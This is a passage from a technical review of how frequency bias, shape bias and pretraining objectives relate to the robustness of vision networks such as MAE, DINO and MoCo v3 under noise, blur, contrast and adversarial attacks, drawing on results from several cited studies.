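Most photographs have far more power, which is amplitude squared, at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. For example, a photograph might have a power of 90 in its low-frequency band and 10 in its high-frequency band.

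If an image has a power of 90 in the low band and 10 in the high band, noise with a power of 5 in each band leaves signal-to-noise ratios of 18 and 2. Blur that cuts the amplitude of the high band to a tenth cuts its power to a hundredth, from 10 to 0.1, and leaves the low band at 90. Lowering the contrast to 0.3 multiplies every amplitude by 0.3 and every power by 0.09. This reduces the powers to 8.1 and 0.9, so the low band still has nine times the power of the high band.

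A network that relies on high frequencies should do worse with both noise and blur. Lowering contrast weakens low and high frequencies by the same factor, so a frequency bias gives little reason to expect one network to do worse than another.

Noise and blur can still affect the same network differently. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from the low and high frequency bands and labels an image "cat" if the total is above zero. For a photograph of a cat, the low band contributes 1 and the high band 3. If blur reduces the high band's contribution to 0.3, the total falls from 4 to 1.3 and the label is still correct. Noise can change that contribution from 3 to −2, which makes the total −1 and the label wrong. Because noise can add false evidence, it can harm a network that responds to high frequencies even if the network doesn't need them. Blur only removes evidence, so it does much harm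 only if the network needs high frequencies.

With contrast at 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and the answer is again "cat". If the classifier required a total above 2, it would fail on the faint picture. Sensitivity to contrast may thus depend on whether a network only recognizes patterns above a certain strength, whatever their frequency.

Noise is also the clearest test of how MoCo v3's frequency bias affects its robustness. The model's pretraining includes random blurring and contrast changes but no added noise, so good results on blurred or low-contrast images could come from that training instead of the bias.

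### Why contrast is called a low-frequency corruption

Researchers often call lowered contrast a "low-frequency corruption", although it weakens all frequencies equally. The reason is a measurement from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They subtract the original image $X$ from the corrupted image $C(X)$ and compute how much of the difference lies at high frequencies:

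$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. For the photograph with powers of 90 and 10, the results are:

| Corruption | Power of the difference, low band | Power of the difference, high band | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Blur | 0 | 8.1 | 100% |
| Contrast lowered to 0.3 | 44.1 | 4.9 | 10% |

Lowering the contrast removes 70% of the amplitude at every frequency, so the difference between the original and the altered image is a scaled copy of the photograph. That difference is mostly low-frequency because the photograph is. Fog fits the "low-frequency" label better because it also adds a broad haze.

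Lowering contrast removes the same proportion of power from the low and high frequency bands, but the low band loses far more in absolute terms. If absolute changes are what disrupt a network, low contrast should impair a network that relies on low frequencies more than one that relies on high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50s that filter every image before processing it, which forces a frequency bias on them. Their accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was:

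| Filter | Intact images | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 44.9 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 57.2 |
| Low-pass | 70.8 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 |
| High-pass | 75.0 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 49.1 | 64.6 |

The results for noise and blur match the predictions. The low-pass network also loses ten points on contrast, about twice its loss on intact images, which favors the prediction from absolute changes. But on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small corrupted images, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 78.1%, so a high-frequency bias doesn't reliably help with contrast.

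A corruption's spectrum does not fully predict robustness either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same average spectrum as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the content of photographs is at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) groups noise and blur as high-frequency corruptions, but describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as less obvious.

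A low-frequency bias might put contrastive ViTs at some disadvantage on low-contrast images, but this is much less certain than their expected advantage on noisy ones.

### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Park and colleagues tested the prediction for noise directly, using a method from Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* The method adds noise from a single frequency band to an image $x_0$:

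$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot M_f\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M_f$ keeps one frequency band and sets the rest to zero. The researcher moves the band from low to high frequencies and records how much accuracy the network loses at each position.

Park and Kim used this test to compare a ViT with a ResNet. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet more, while the ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. They argue that self-attention works as a low-pass filter because it averages over tokens. Architecture alone can therefore affect sensitivity to frequency, but it can't explain a difference between MoCo v3 and SimMIM, which share a ViT design.

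With linear probing, high-frequency noise lowered SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo v3's, even though SimMIM starts about twenty points lower and so has less accuracy to lose. But a weak linear classifier may have narrow margins, so that any disturbance can change its predictions. After fine-tuning, which allows a fairer comparison, Park and colleagues still found SimMIM more vulnerable to high-frequency noise, but the gap was smaller.

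The noise test and the Fourier analysis of the features cover almost entirely different frequencies. The test uses bands 0.1π wide on a scale from 0 to π, where π is a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A wave with frequency $\omega$ repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ pixels, so a wave as long as a 16-pixel patch has a frequency of 0.125π, and most of the scale covers detail finer than a patch. The highest frequency the token grid can represent is one cycle per 32 pixels, or 0.0625π, which is within the lowest band of the noise test.

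SimMIM evidently responds more than MoCo v3 to fine detail inside patches. Park and colleagues take this as further evidence that SimMIM is biased toward texture. But high-frequency noise also disturbs sharp contours, so the test can't show whether the network was using texture, such as fur, or shape, such as the edge of an ear.

Comparing bands requires more care than comparing networks within a band. If the mask is a ring in the two-dimensional spectrum, the ring from 0.9π to π contains 19 times as many frequencies as the disk from 0 to 0.1π, so the high band receives far more noise power unless the researcher rescales the noise. A network could therefore lose more accuracy in the high band without being especially sensitive to high frequencies.

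### Why is MAE vulnerable to adversarial attacks?

Evidence about MAE comes mainly from adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes a classifier fail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared five ViT-B/16s after fine-tuning on ImageNet. One of its attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. The smaller of the two limits used was 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

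AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, used the same limit. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Pretraining | Intact images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 |

MAE is more accurate than the supervised network on intact images but 11.9 points less accurate under PGD. Masking alone can't explain this, because BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, though they predict discrete codes instead of pixels. Huang and colleagues argue that predicting pixels makes MAE concentrate on fine details not needed to recognize an object. This fits the MAE they describe, which predicts normalized pixels and so, as noted earlier, gives faint patterns as much weight as strong ones.

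Two tests measured frequency dependence. In the first, removing medium and high frequencies from the images made MAE less accurate than the supervised network, BEiT and PeCo. The second measured how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each frequency, and MAE was relatively more sensitive to medium and high frequencies. Fine-tuned MAE thus seems both to rely on these frequencies and to be sensitive to changes in them, which should make it vulnerable to blur as well as noise.

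Huang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by adding a second loss to MAE's pretraining. This loss compares the features that a small pretrained ViT extracts from the reconstruction and the original, instead of comparing their pixels. Under PGD with a limit of 1, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, and accuracy on intact images rose slightly. This supports the idea that the target matters, although some of the gain may have come from knowledge transferred from the small ViT.

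Some of MAE's weakness to these attacks may also come from fine-tuning rather than from the pretrained encoder. The attacks changed the features of MAE, BEiT and PeCo by similar amounts in most layers, but changed MAE's much more in the last three. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning alters these layers most in MAE, because features learned from pixels are further from what classification requires.

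They also propose a remedy that leaves MAE unchanged. It sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters and uses their labels to learn one frequency pattern per cluster. For a new image, it finds the nearest cluster and adds that cluster's pattern to the image's medium and high frequencies. It then sums the classifier's scores for the altered and original images.

At a limit of 1, this raised MAE's accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 69.3% and lowered its accuracy on intact images by 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 0% to 15.9%. An image counts as robustly classified only if no allowed change makes the classifier fail, so the 69.3% mostly reflects PGD missing changes that AutoAttack could find. The choice of a cluster also blocks the gradients that PGD uses. Huang and colleagues tried a version that lets the gradients through, and accuracy was then 53.8% under PGD and 14.0%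 under AutoAttack.

The frequency range of the added pattern matters. When the pattern was restricted to lower frequencies, accuracy was only 2.6% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. This is consistent with a weakness at medium and high frequencies, but adding the pattern also helped the supervised network, BEiT and PeCo, so the benefit doesn't depend on a problem unique to MAE.

A network's weakness to adversarial attacks is a poor basis for predicting its accuracy on ordinary noise. An attack applies the most harmful change, while random noise mostly points in harmless directions, so a network can be very sensitive to attacks and still cope reasonably well with random noise. For example, a 224×224-pixel color image has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gives them all weights of equal magnitude, the worst possible change moves its score about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far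 as a typical random change of the same size.

Adversarial changes also aren't always high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs, but attacks on a network trained to resist them were concentrated at lower frequencies.

### Does shape bias predict robustness?

If shape is low-frequency, networks with a stronger shape bias should be more robust to noise and blur. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes. They altered the training images in several ways, such as converting them to edge maps (black-and-white line drawings that keep outlines and discard surface texture) or giving them the style of a painting. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs,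 and all reached about 87% accuracy on intact images.

| Additional training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

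Edge maps made the network give four times as many shape answers but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the baseline. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and robustness is about −0.14, though six is too few for a precise estimate. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylized images help because they add variety to the training data, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a side effect.

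The edge-map network also shows why shape bias and low-frequency bias need separate tests. Thin black-and-white lines contain a lot of high-frequency power, so training on them can teach a network to use shape without making it favor low frequencies. The edge-map network was 6.5 points more accurate than the baseline on speckle noise but only 1.5 points more accurate on Gaussian blur, and it was less accurate than the baseline on frost and pixelation.

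Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the scaling and shifting parameters of the ordinary network's normalization layers on each corruption, leaving the convolutional filters unchanged. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The network therefore already had many of the features it needed, and much of its failure came from how strongly it weighted them. The same distinction applies to shape, which a network can encode without using it to classify.

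The connection looks closer in a study that followed one network through training. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) examined checkpoints of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from random initialization to epoch 65. Early in training, the network had a strong texture bias and lost much of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. The texture bias and the accuracy loss then both declined, with a correlation of 0.618 between them.

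Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that a shift toward abstract, shape-based features made the network more robust. But many properties of a network change together as it learns, so texture bias and noise sensitivity could correlate without one causing the other. Accuracy on intact images was also rising, and controlling for it with the correlations they report lowers the correlation between texture bias and noise sensitivity from 0.618 to about 0.48. Noise sensitivity was more strongly correlated with agreement with human ratings of image quality, at 0.836.

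The study's noise test used CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Enlarging them to the 224 pixels that a standard ViT-B/16 takes makes each noisy pixel seven pixels wide. Noise that alternates between neighboring pixels then repeats every 14 pixels, nearly the width of a 16-pixel patch. This is much coarser than the high-frequency noise that separated SimMIM from MoCo v3. The study didn't test blur or contrast.

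### Can frequency bias explain differences between networks?

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, some with contrastive pretraining, some with unusual augmentations, and others on adversarial images. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because ResNets and ViTs may differ in both frequency bias and robustness for unrelated reasons.

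To measure low-frequency bias, they tested each network on images that kept only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the spectrum. They averaged the four accuracies and divided by accuracy on intact images. A network with 76% accuracy on intact images and an average of 48% on the filtered ones has a low-frequency bias of 48/76 ≈ 0.63. They measured high-frequency bias the same way, using high-pass filters.

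Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted and naturally difficult images, but it did correlate with resistance to adversarial attacks. When Gavrikov and Keuper left out the adversarially trained networks, low-frequency bias had a moderate positive correlation with robustness to corrupted and difficult images, though networks with similar biases often had quite different accuracies. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with more low-frequency bias tended to be less accurate on these images.

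More surprisingly, high-frequency bias correlated positively with every kind of generalization except adversarial robustness, although the gains leveled off or reversed beyond a certain point. The score measures how well a network can classify from high frequencies alone, not how much it depends on them when low frequencies are also present, so this result does not necessarily contradict the prediction that reliance on high frequencies makes a network fragile. A network that can use both bands may have an advantage when one of them is damaged. Even the highest-scoring network recognized only 9% of the high-pass images on average.

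Gavrikov and Keuper also located the frequency band in which noise disrupts each network most. The center of this band didn't correlate with results on any of their benchmarks. Shape bias and low-frequency bias correlated at 0.66, but with clear exceptions. A network trained on stylized images used shape more than the baseline (a shape bias of 0.81 versus 0.21) but was worse at using low frequencies (a low-frequency bias of 0.56 versus 0.63).

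They conclude that no single bias explains generalization. Their main set of networks includes contrastive ResNets but no masked ones, which limits the comparison between view matching and masking. An appendix adds ViT-B/16s from five sources, including MAE and DINO, but these are too few to establish a correlation within either family.

Their robustness score also tests the predictions for noise, blur and contrast only coarsely, because it averages many corruptions together with naturally difficult photographs. A frequency bias can improve accuracy on some corruptions and reduce it on others with little effect on the average. The low-pass ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues tested was eight points more accurate than the unfiltered network on defocus blur and ten points less accurate on contrast, but its average accuracy over twelve corruptions was within two points of the unfiltered network's.

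## How do the two families fare on corrupted images?

If masked networks rely more on fine detail than view-matching networks do, noise and blur should reduce their accuracy more. After fine-tuning, MAE makes more errors on ImageNet-C than DINO and MoCo v3, though all three are about equally accurate on uncorrupted images. It is harder to tell whether frequency is the reason, because the best-matched comparison gives only an average over all 15 corruptions, and the studies of individual corruptions differ from it in important ways.

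### Fine-tuned ViT-Bs on ImageNet-C

The best-matched comparison comes from Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues (2022), in *MultiMAE*. They tested ViT-B networks that had learned from ImageNet photographs with DINO, MoCo v3 or MAE, plus DeiT, a ViT trained on labels from the start. The self-supervised networks first went through fine-tuning on the ImageNet labels. Bachmann and colleagues then ran all the classifiers on altered test sets without any further training. Besides ImageNet-C, these included ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings:

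| Pretraining | Intact images (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (DeiT) | 81.8 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 31.4 |
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMAE | 83.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 37.1 |

DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE are within half a point of one another in accuracy on intact images, so that can't explain why MAE's mCE is 6.1 points higher than DINO's. If AlexNet misclassifies about 80% of the corrupted images, the gap amounts to roughly five extra errors per hundred images. MAE's mCE is also higher than DeiT's, even though DeiT is 1.5 points less accurate on intact images.

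The fine-tuning recipe probably didn't put MAE at a disadvantage, because it comes from the MAE paper. It lasts 100 epochs and includes random distortions and blends of training images. But Bachmann and colleagues pretrained this MAE themselves, and the original release is 0.3 points more accurate on intact images, at 83.6%. They don't give an mCE for it, but that difference in accuracy is small next to the gap of 6.1 in mCE.

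MAE has no such disadvantage on renditions and sketches. Its accuracy falls between DINO's and MoCo v3's on sketches and is slightly higher than both on renditions. A pencil drawing of a cat has little or no natural fur texture, so a network that depended on such texture should have trouble with it. Poor shape recognition is therefore unlikely to explain MAE's errors on ImageNet-C. Frequency could still explain them, because sharp pencil lines contain plenty of high-frequency detail.

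The prediction target may also matter, judging by results from MultiMAE, a method from Bachmann and colleagues. It hides patches of the photograph and of two maps derived from it: a depth map, which gives the distance to each point, and a segmentation map, which assigns each point to a category such as "cat" or "couch". The network receives 98 of the 588 patches and fills in the rest. In the tests above, it receives only the photograph.

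MultiMAE's mCE is 2.5 lower than MAE's, with the same accuracy on intact images. Depth and segmentation maps leave out fine texture, such as a cat's fur, so predicting them may make a network less dependent on it. But both kinds of map came from other networks, and the segmentation network was trained on human annotations, so some of the gain could come indirectly from labels.

The table doesn't reveal which corruptions cause MAE's deficit. Very different results can have the same mCE. DINO would be 6.1 ahead of MAE if it led by 6.1 on every corruption. It would also be 6.1 ahead if it led by 25 on each of the three kinds of noise and by 8 on each of the four kinds of blur, trailed by 15.5 on contrast and tied on the other seven:

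$$\frac{3 \times 25 + 4 \times 8 - 15.5}{15} = 6.1.$$

A similar lead on every corruption would count against a frequency explanation, while a lead concentrated on noise, with a deficit on contrast, would fit it well. The mCE can't distinguish between these patterns because it averages over corruptions. It is particularly uninformative about contrast, which is only one of the 15 corruptions, so a 15-point difference there changes the mCE by only one point. Computing the mCE already requires the error on each corruption, so reporting the 15 errors separately would test the predictions without any new training.

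MAE is also the only network in the table trained purely by filling in hidden parts of photographs. In Huang, Dong and colleagues' adversarial tests, BEiT, another masked-image-modeling network, was more robust than MAE, so MAE's mCE of 51.6 may not be typical of masked image modeling.

### Brightness changes and shuffled images

Fine-tuning changes a network's features, so it is useful to test them before fine-tuning as well. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) does this with released ViTs pretrained on intact ImageNet photographs. It freezes each network and classifies images from other collections by nearest neighbors. Each test image gets its label from the training images with the most similar features, and closer ones count more.

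The study alters the images in three ways. Gamma distortion replaces each color value $x$ with

$$\left\lfloor 255\left(\frac{x}{255}\right)^{\gamma} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the values 64 and 192 become 193 and 240, so the image gets much brighter and the difference between them shrinks from 128 to 47. With $\gamma = 2.5$, the image gets darker. Global shuffling rearranges tiles of the image, similar to the method Burgert and colleagues used. Local shuffling rearranges the pixels within small blocks, which scrambles fine detail but keeps the broad layout.

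Each alteration is the same for every image, including the order of the shuffled tiles or pixels. The study describes this as transforming the entire dataset, so the labeled neighbors apparently undergo the same change as the test images. If so, the test measures whether the classes remain distinguishable after the change, not whether an altered image keeps the same features as the original.

These are the accuracies, in percent, on STL-10, a collection of 96-pixel photographs, and on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide:

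| Images | Network | Intact | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 2.5$ | Tiles shuffled (4 × 4 grid) | Pixels shuffled (4-pixel blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | DINO | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 80.0 |
| STL-10 | MoCo v3 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 74.9 |
| STL-10 | MAE | 90.7 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO | 83.9 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 77.4 | 53.1 | 40.8 |
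| CIFAR-100 | MAE | 53.7 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 34.2 |

On STL-10, MAE loses 7.2 points under the brighter gamma setting, while DINO and MoCo v3 each lose less than one. Gamma distortion is the nearest thing to a contrast change in this study, though it differs from lowering contrast because it stretches the darkest tones while compressing the others. There is no sign of the greater harm to view-matching networks that a low-frequency bias might lead us to expect. The random brightness and contrast changes in DINO's and MoCo v3's pretraining may be enough to explain their good results.

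Two ViTs trained on labels differ by almost as much. With $\gamma = 0.2$, an original ViT loses 7.1 points on STL-10 and DeiT loses 1.1. Large losses under gamma distortion are therefore not unique to masked networks.

Pixel shuffling is closer to a test of high frequencies. Enlarging an STL-10 image to 224 pixels makes each 4-pixel block about 9 pixels wide, so the shuffling mostly disturbs details smaller than a patch. MAE loses 30.6 points, DINO 19.0 and MoCo v3 23.0. We would expect MAE to lose the most if its features depended more on fine detail.

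But MAE also loses the most from tile shuffling, with a drop of 18.2 points against 3.6 for DINO and 6.7 for MoCo v3. Here the ranking should be the reverse if MAE relied on texture and the other two on global shape, because tile shuffling destroys global shape and leaves most of the texture alone. MAE's frozen features do worse under both kinds of shuffling, which looks more like a general fragility than a preference for one kind of information. (Finer tiles, or pixel shuffling in larger blocks, reduce all three networks to around 50% on STL-10, and the differences between them mostly disappear.)

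On CIFAR-100, MAE starts with much lower accuracy than DINO and MoCo v3 and is still the least accurate of the three after pixel shuffling. It loses only 19.5 points, compared with 39.1 for DINO and 41.5 for MoCo v3, which seems to reverse the ranking only because it has less accuracy to begin with. Enlarging the images from 32 to 224 pixels also makes the 4-pixel blocks 28 pixels wide, larger than a patch, so on CIFAR-100 this is no longer a test of very fine detail.

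To allow for different starting points, the study divides each loss by the accuracy on intact images:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy on intact images} - \text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on intact images}}.$$

This doesn't solve the problem when the starting accuracies are 30 points apart, and according to the study, $\Delta$ can be unreliable in such cases. With $\gamma = 0.2$, DINO loses 8.1 points on CIFAR-100, or 9.7% of its accuracy, while MAE loses 6.0 points, or 11.1%. MAE is therefore more robust than DINO in absolute terms but less robust relative to its starting accuracy. The STL-10 results deserve more weight because the three networks start closer together there, although MAE still begins 7 to 8 points behind.

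### Corruption in the pretraining images

Corruption can also affect the images a network learns from. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tests both cases, though it includes no masked networks. View-matching methods are generally more robust than supervised learning when the network learns from intact photographs and then has to classify altered ones, but less robust when the pretraining images themselves have shuffled tiles or pixels. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an earlier version of MoCo loses 28.0% of its accuracy on average after such pretraining, while a supervised network loses only 6.7%.

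The likely reason is that the corruption interferes with the cropping. Two crops of an ordinary photograph usually show parts of a recognizable scene, but two crops of a shuffled photograph show different jumbles. When the study cropped the CIFAR-10 images first and shuffled the tiles afterward, MoCo's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.6%. A method can therefore be robust to corrupted test images and still learn poorly from corrupted pretraining images.

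This distinction matters for the experiment in which Van Assel and colleagues compared MAE and DINO with BYOL, an older self-distillation method. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet-100 for 500 epochs and measured accuracy with linear probing. MAE and DINO were ViT-B/16s, but BYOL was a ResNet-50, so only the comparison between MAE and DINO keeps the architecture fixed. The images had one of three corruptions from ImageNet-C. The table gives the accuracy in percent at the lowest and highest severity:

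| Network | Pixelation, severity 1 → 5 | Gaussian noise, severity 1 → 5 | Zoom blur, severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

Van Assel and colleagues summarize these results as average drops of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, relative to each network's accuracy at severity 1. In percentage points, the average losses are 15.9, 7.2 and 8.4. MAE loses about twice as much as DINO by either measure.

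Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the pretraining images, and each image kept the same corruption in every epoch. Each accuracy in the table should therefore come from a separately pretrained network. They don't state whether they also corrupted the ImageNet-100 test images. In related experiments on CIFAR-10, they tested networks on both intact images and images with the same corruption as the training set.

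The experiment therefore mainly measures how well each method learns from damaged photographs, whereas an ordinary ImageNet-C test measures whether features learned from intact photographs still work on damaged ones. Van Assel and colleagues attribute MAE's difficulty to having to reconstruct irrelevant variation. In noisy images, this variation includes random grain in the hidden patches, which no network could predict from the visible ones. This explanation doesn't assume that the features MAE learns from clean images are biased toward texture or high frequencies.

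The three corruptions are also too similar to test a frequency explanation. Pixelation replaces small blocks of pixels with single colors, so it damages high frequencies, as noise and blur do. From severity 1 to 5, MAE drops 9.6 points more than DINO under pixelation, 8.2 more under noise and 8.3 more under zoom blur. MAE's larger drops could come from a dependence on high frequencies or from a general difficulty in learning from poor images. A corruption that affects fine detail no more than broad structure, such as lowered contrast, would help separate the two explanations.

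Relative to zoom blur, noise hurts MAE no more than it hurts DINO in these figures. MAE loses 4.0 points more from noise than from zoom blur, and DINO loses 4.1 more. The severity levels of noise and blur aren't calibrated against each other, but both networks were tested at the same levels.

View-matching networks also have trouble learning from some corrupted images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used ResNet-50s, the accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method, could fall from about 80% to 40% as corruptions such as fog or frost became more severe. A supervised network with the same augmentations lost much less accuracy. Adding the same kind of corruption to the augmentations helped. With fog of severity 4 in the dataset, extra random fog during training raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%.

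The experiment doesn't show that a low-frequency bias explains fog's effect on SimCLR, even though fog is mostly a low-frequency corruption. Extra fog in the augmentations repaired much of the damage without changing the objective. The experiment also included no masked network, and contrast wasn't among its 16 corruptions.

### Blur and the similarity of embeddings

A more favorable picture of MAE comes from Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*. They blurred images from ten ImageNet classes, 50 images per class, and gave them to a ViT-B that had gone through MAE pretraining and then fine-tuning. They averaged the patch tokens of each image into one vector, or embedding, and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sharp and blurred versions. Here are six of their ten levels of blur:

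| Blur level | Width of the blur window (pixels) | Average cosine similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 | 0.966 | 89.8 |
| IV | 5 | 0.907 | 87.4 |
| V | 7 | 0.884 | 82.6 |
| VIII | 7 | 0.852 | 81.2 |
| IX | 11 | 0.793 | 80.8 |
| X | 11 | 0.790 | 80.8 |

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that MAE's representations are quite robust. The accuracies show that the fine-tuned network can recognize most of these images without their finest detail. They reveal little about blur that affects larger structures, because even the widest blur covers a window of only 11 pixels, less than the width of a patch. It would remove the cat's whiskers and the weave of the sofa, while leaving the cat's outline soft but easily visible.

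The study also doesn't show whether MAE is more sensitive to blur than DINO or MoCo v3, because it includes no view-matching network. Huang, Dong and colleagues found that removing medium and high frequencies hurt MAE more than it hurt several other networks. MAE could depend more on fine detail than those networks and still stay above 80% accuracy on ten classes.

The similarities are even harder to interpret than the accuracies. At the strongest blur, the average similarity is 0.79, but this isn't a typical value for an individual image. Correctly classified images average about 0.915 and misclassified ones about 0.289. With an accuracy of 80.8%, the two groups combine to

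$$0.808 \times 0.915 + 0.192 \times 0.289 \approx 0.79.$$

Blur barely changes the direction of the embedding for most images and changes it drastically for the rest, and the average conceals this.

Similarity and accuracy don't fall in proportion from level to level either. Between levels IV and V, similarity drops by 0.023 while accuracy drops by 4.8 points. Between levels VIII and IX, similarity drops by 0.059, more than twice as much, while accuracy drops by 0.4 points.

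The reason is that a classifier depends on some directions in the embedding much more than on others. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the answer is "cat" if the second is positive and "dog" if it is negative:

| Sharp image | Blurred image | Cosine similarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | changes from "cat" to "dog" |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.45 | remains "cat" |

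The large first number in the top row keeps the similarity high but doesn't affect the answer. A large common component also raises similarities for MoCo's tokens, so similarities are hard to compare between networks. It would help to know how similar the embeddings of two different sharp images are. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 0.8, a similarity of 0.79 between a sharp cat and a blurred one isn't reassuring.

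*Align & Invert* (Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras, 2025) restores blurred and low-resolution images with the help of DINOv2, a view-matching network whose features the paper describes as stable under such degradations. Stable features are useful for restoring an image, but they don't establish how many blurred images a classifier would get right.

### What MAE's results suggest about noise and contrast

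Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned MAE on ImageNet-C. Accuracy declines gradually as severity increases but stays above 75% for all the weather corruptions, defocus and motion blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. It declines more steeply with noise. They give no separate figures for individual corruptions.

These accuracies are surprisingly high. Bachmann and colleagues found an mCE of 51.6 for MAE, which corresponds to an average error of about 41%, or an accuracy of 59%, if AlexNet misclassifies about 80% of the corrupted images. Accuracies above 75% for so many corruptions suggest that Shrivastava and colleagues tested on their ten classes rather than all 1,000, or that their figures come mainly from the milder severities. The order of the corruptions is therefore more informative than the accuracies.

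That order matches what a high-frequency bias predicts for noise and contrast. The mild effect of blur fits less well with the idea that MAE needs high frequencies to classify, but it does fit a network that responds to fine detail and can classify without it.

This is still weak support for a difference between the two families. The order might be typical of any ViT fine-tuned with strong augmentations, and DINO or MoCo v3 could show the same order on the same images. The unfiltered ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues tested did not show it, since it was about equally accurate on Gaussian noise and on lowered contrast, but that network differs from MAE in architecture, pretraining and augmentation. A fair test would pretrain MAE and either DINO or MoCo v3 on intact photographs, fine-tune them identically, and report separate errors for noise, blur and contrast. None of the comparisons above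 meets all of these conditions.

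## How much of the difference is due to the objective?

DINO and MoCo v3 differ from MAE in their image augmentations as well as their loss functions. They blur images and change their contrast during pretraining, while MAE does not, which could explain some of DINO's and MoCo v3's robustness. In experiments on convolutional networks, such distortions affected shape bias considerably more than whether the network was trained with a contrastive loss or with ordinary labels. A ViT's robustness also depends on its size, its training recipe and its training images.

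### Distortions during pretraining

Chen and colleagues train MoCo v3 with random crops, horizontal flips, color jittering, grayscale conversion, blurring and solarization. Color jittering randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast and hue, and solarization inverts the brightest pixels. Caron and colleagues train DINO with large and small crops, color jittering, Gaussian blur and solarization. MAE's standard recipe uses only random crops and flips.

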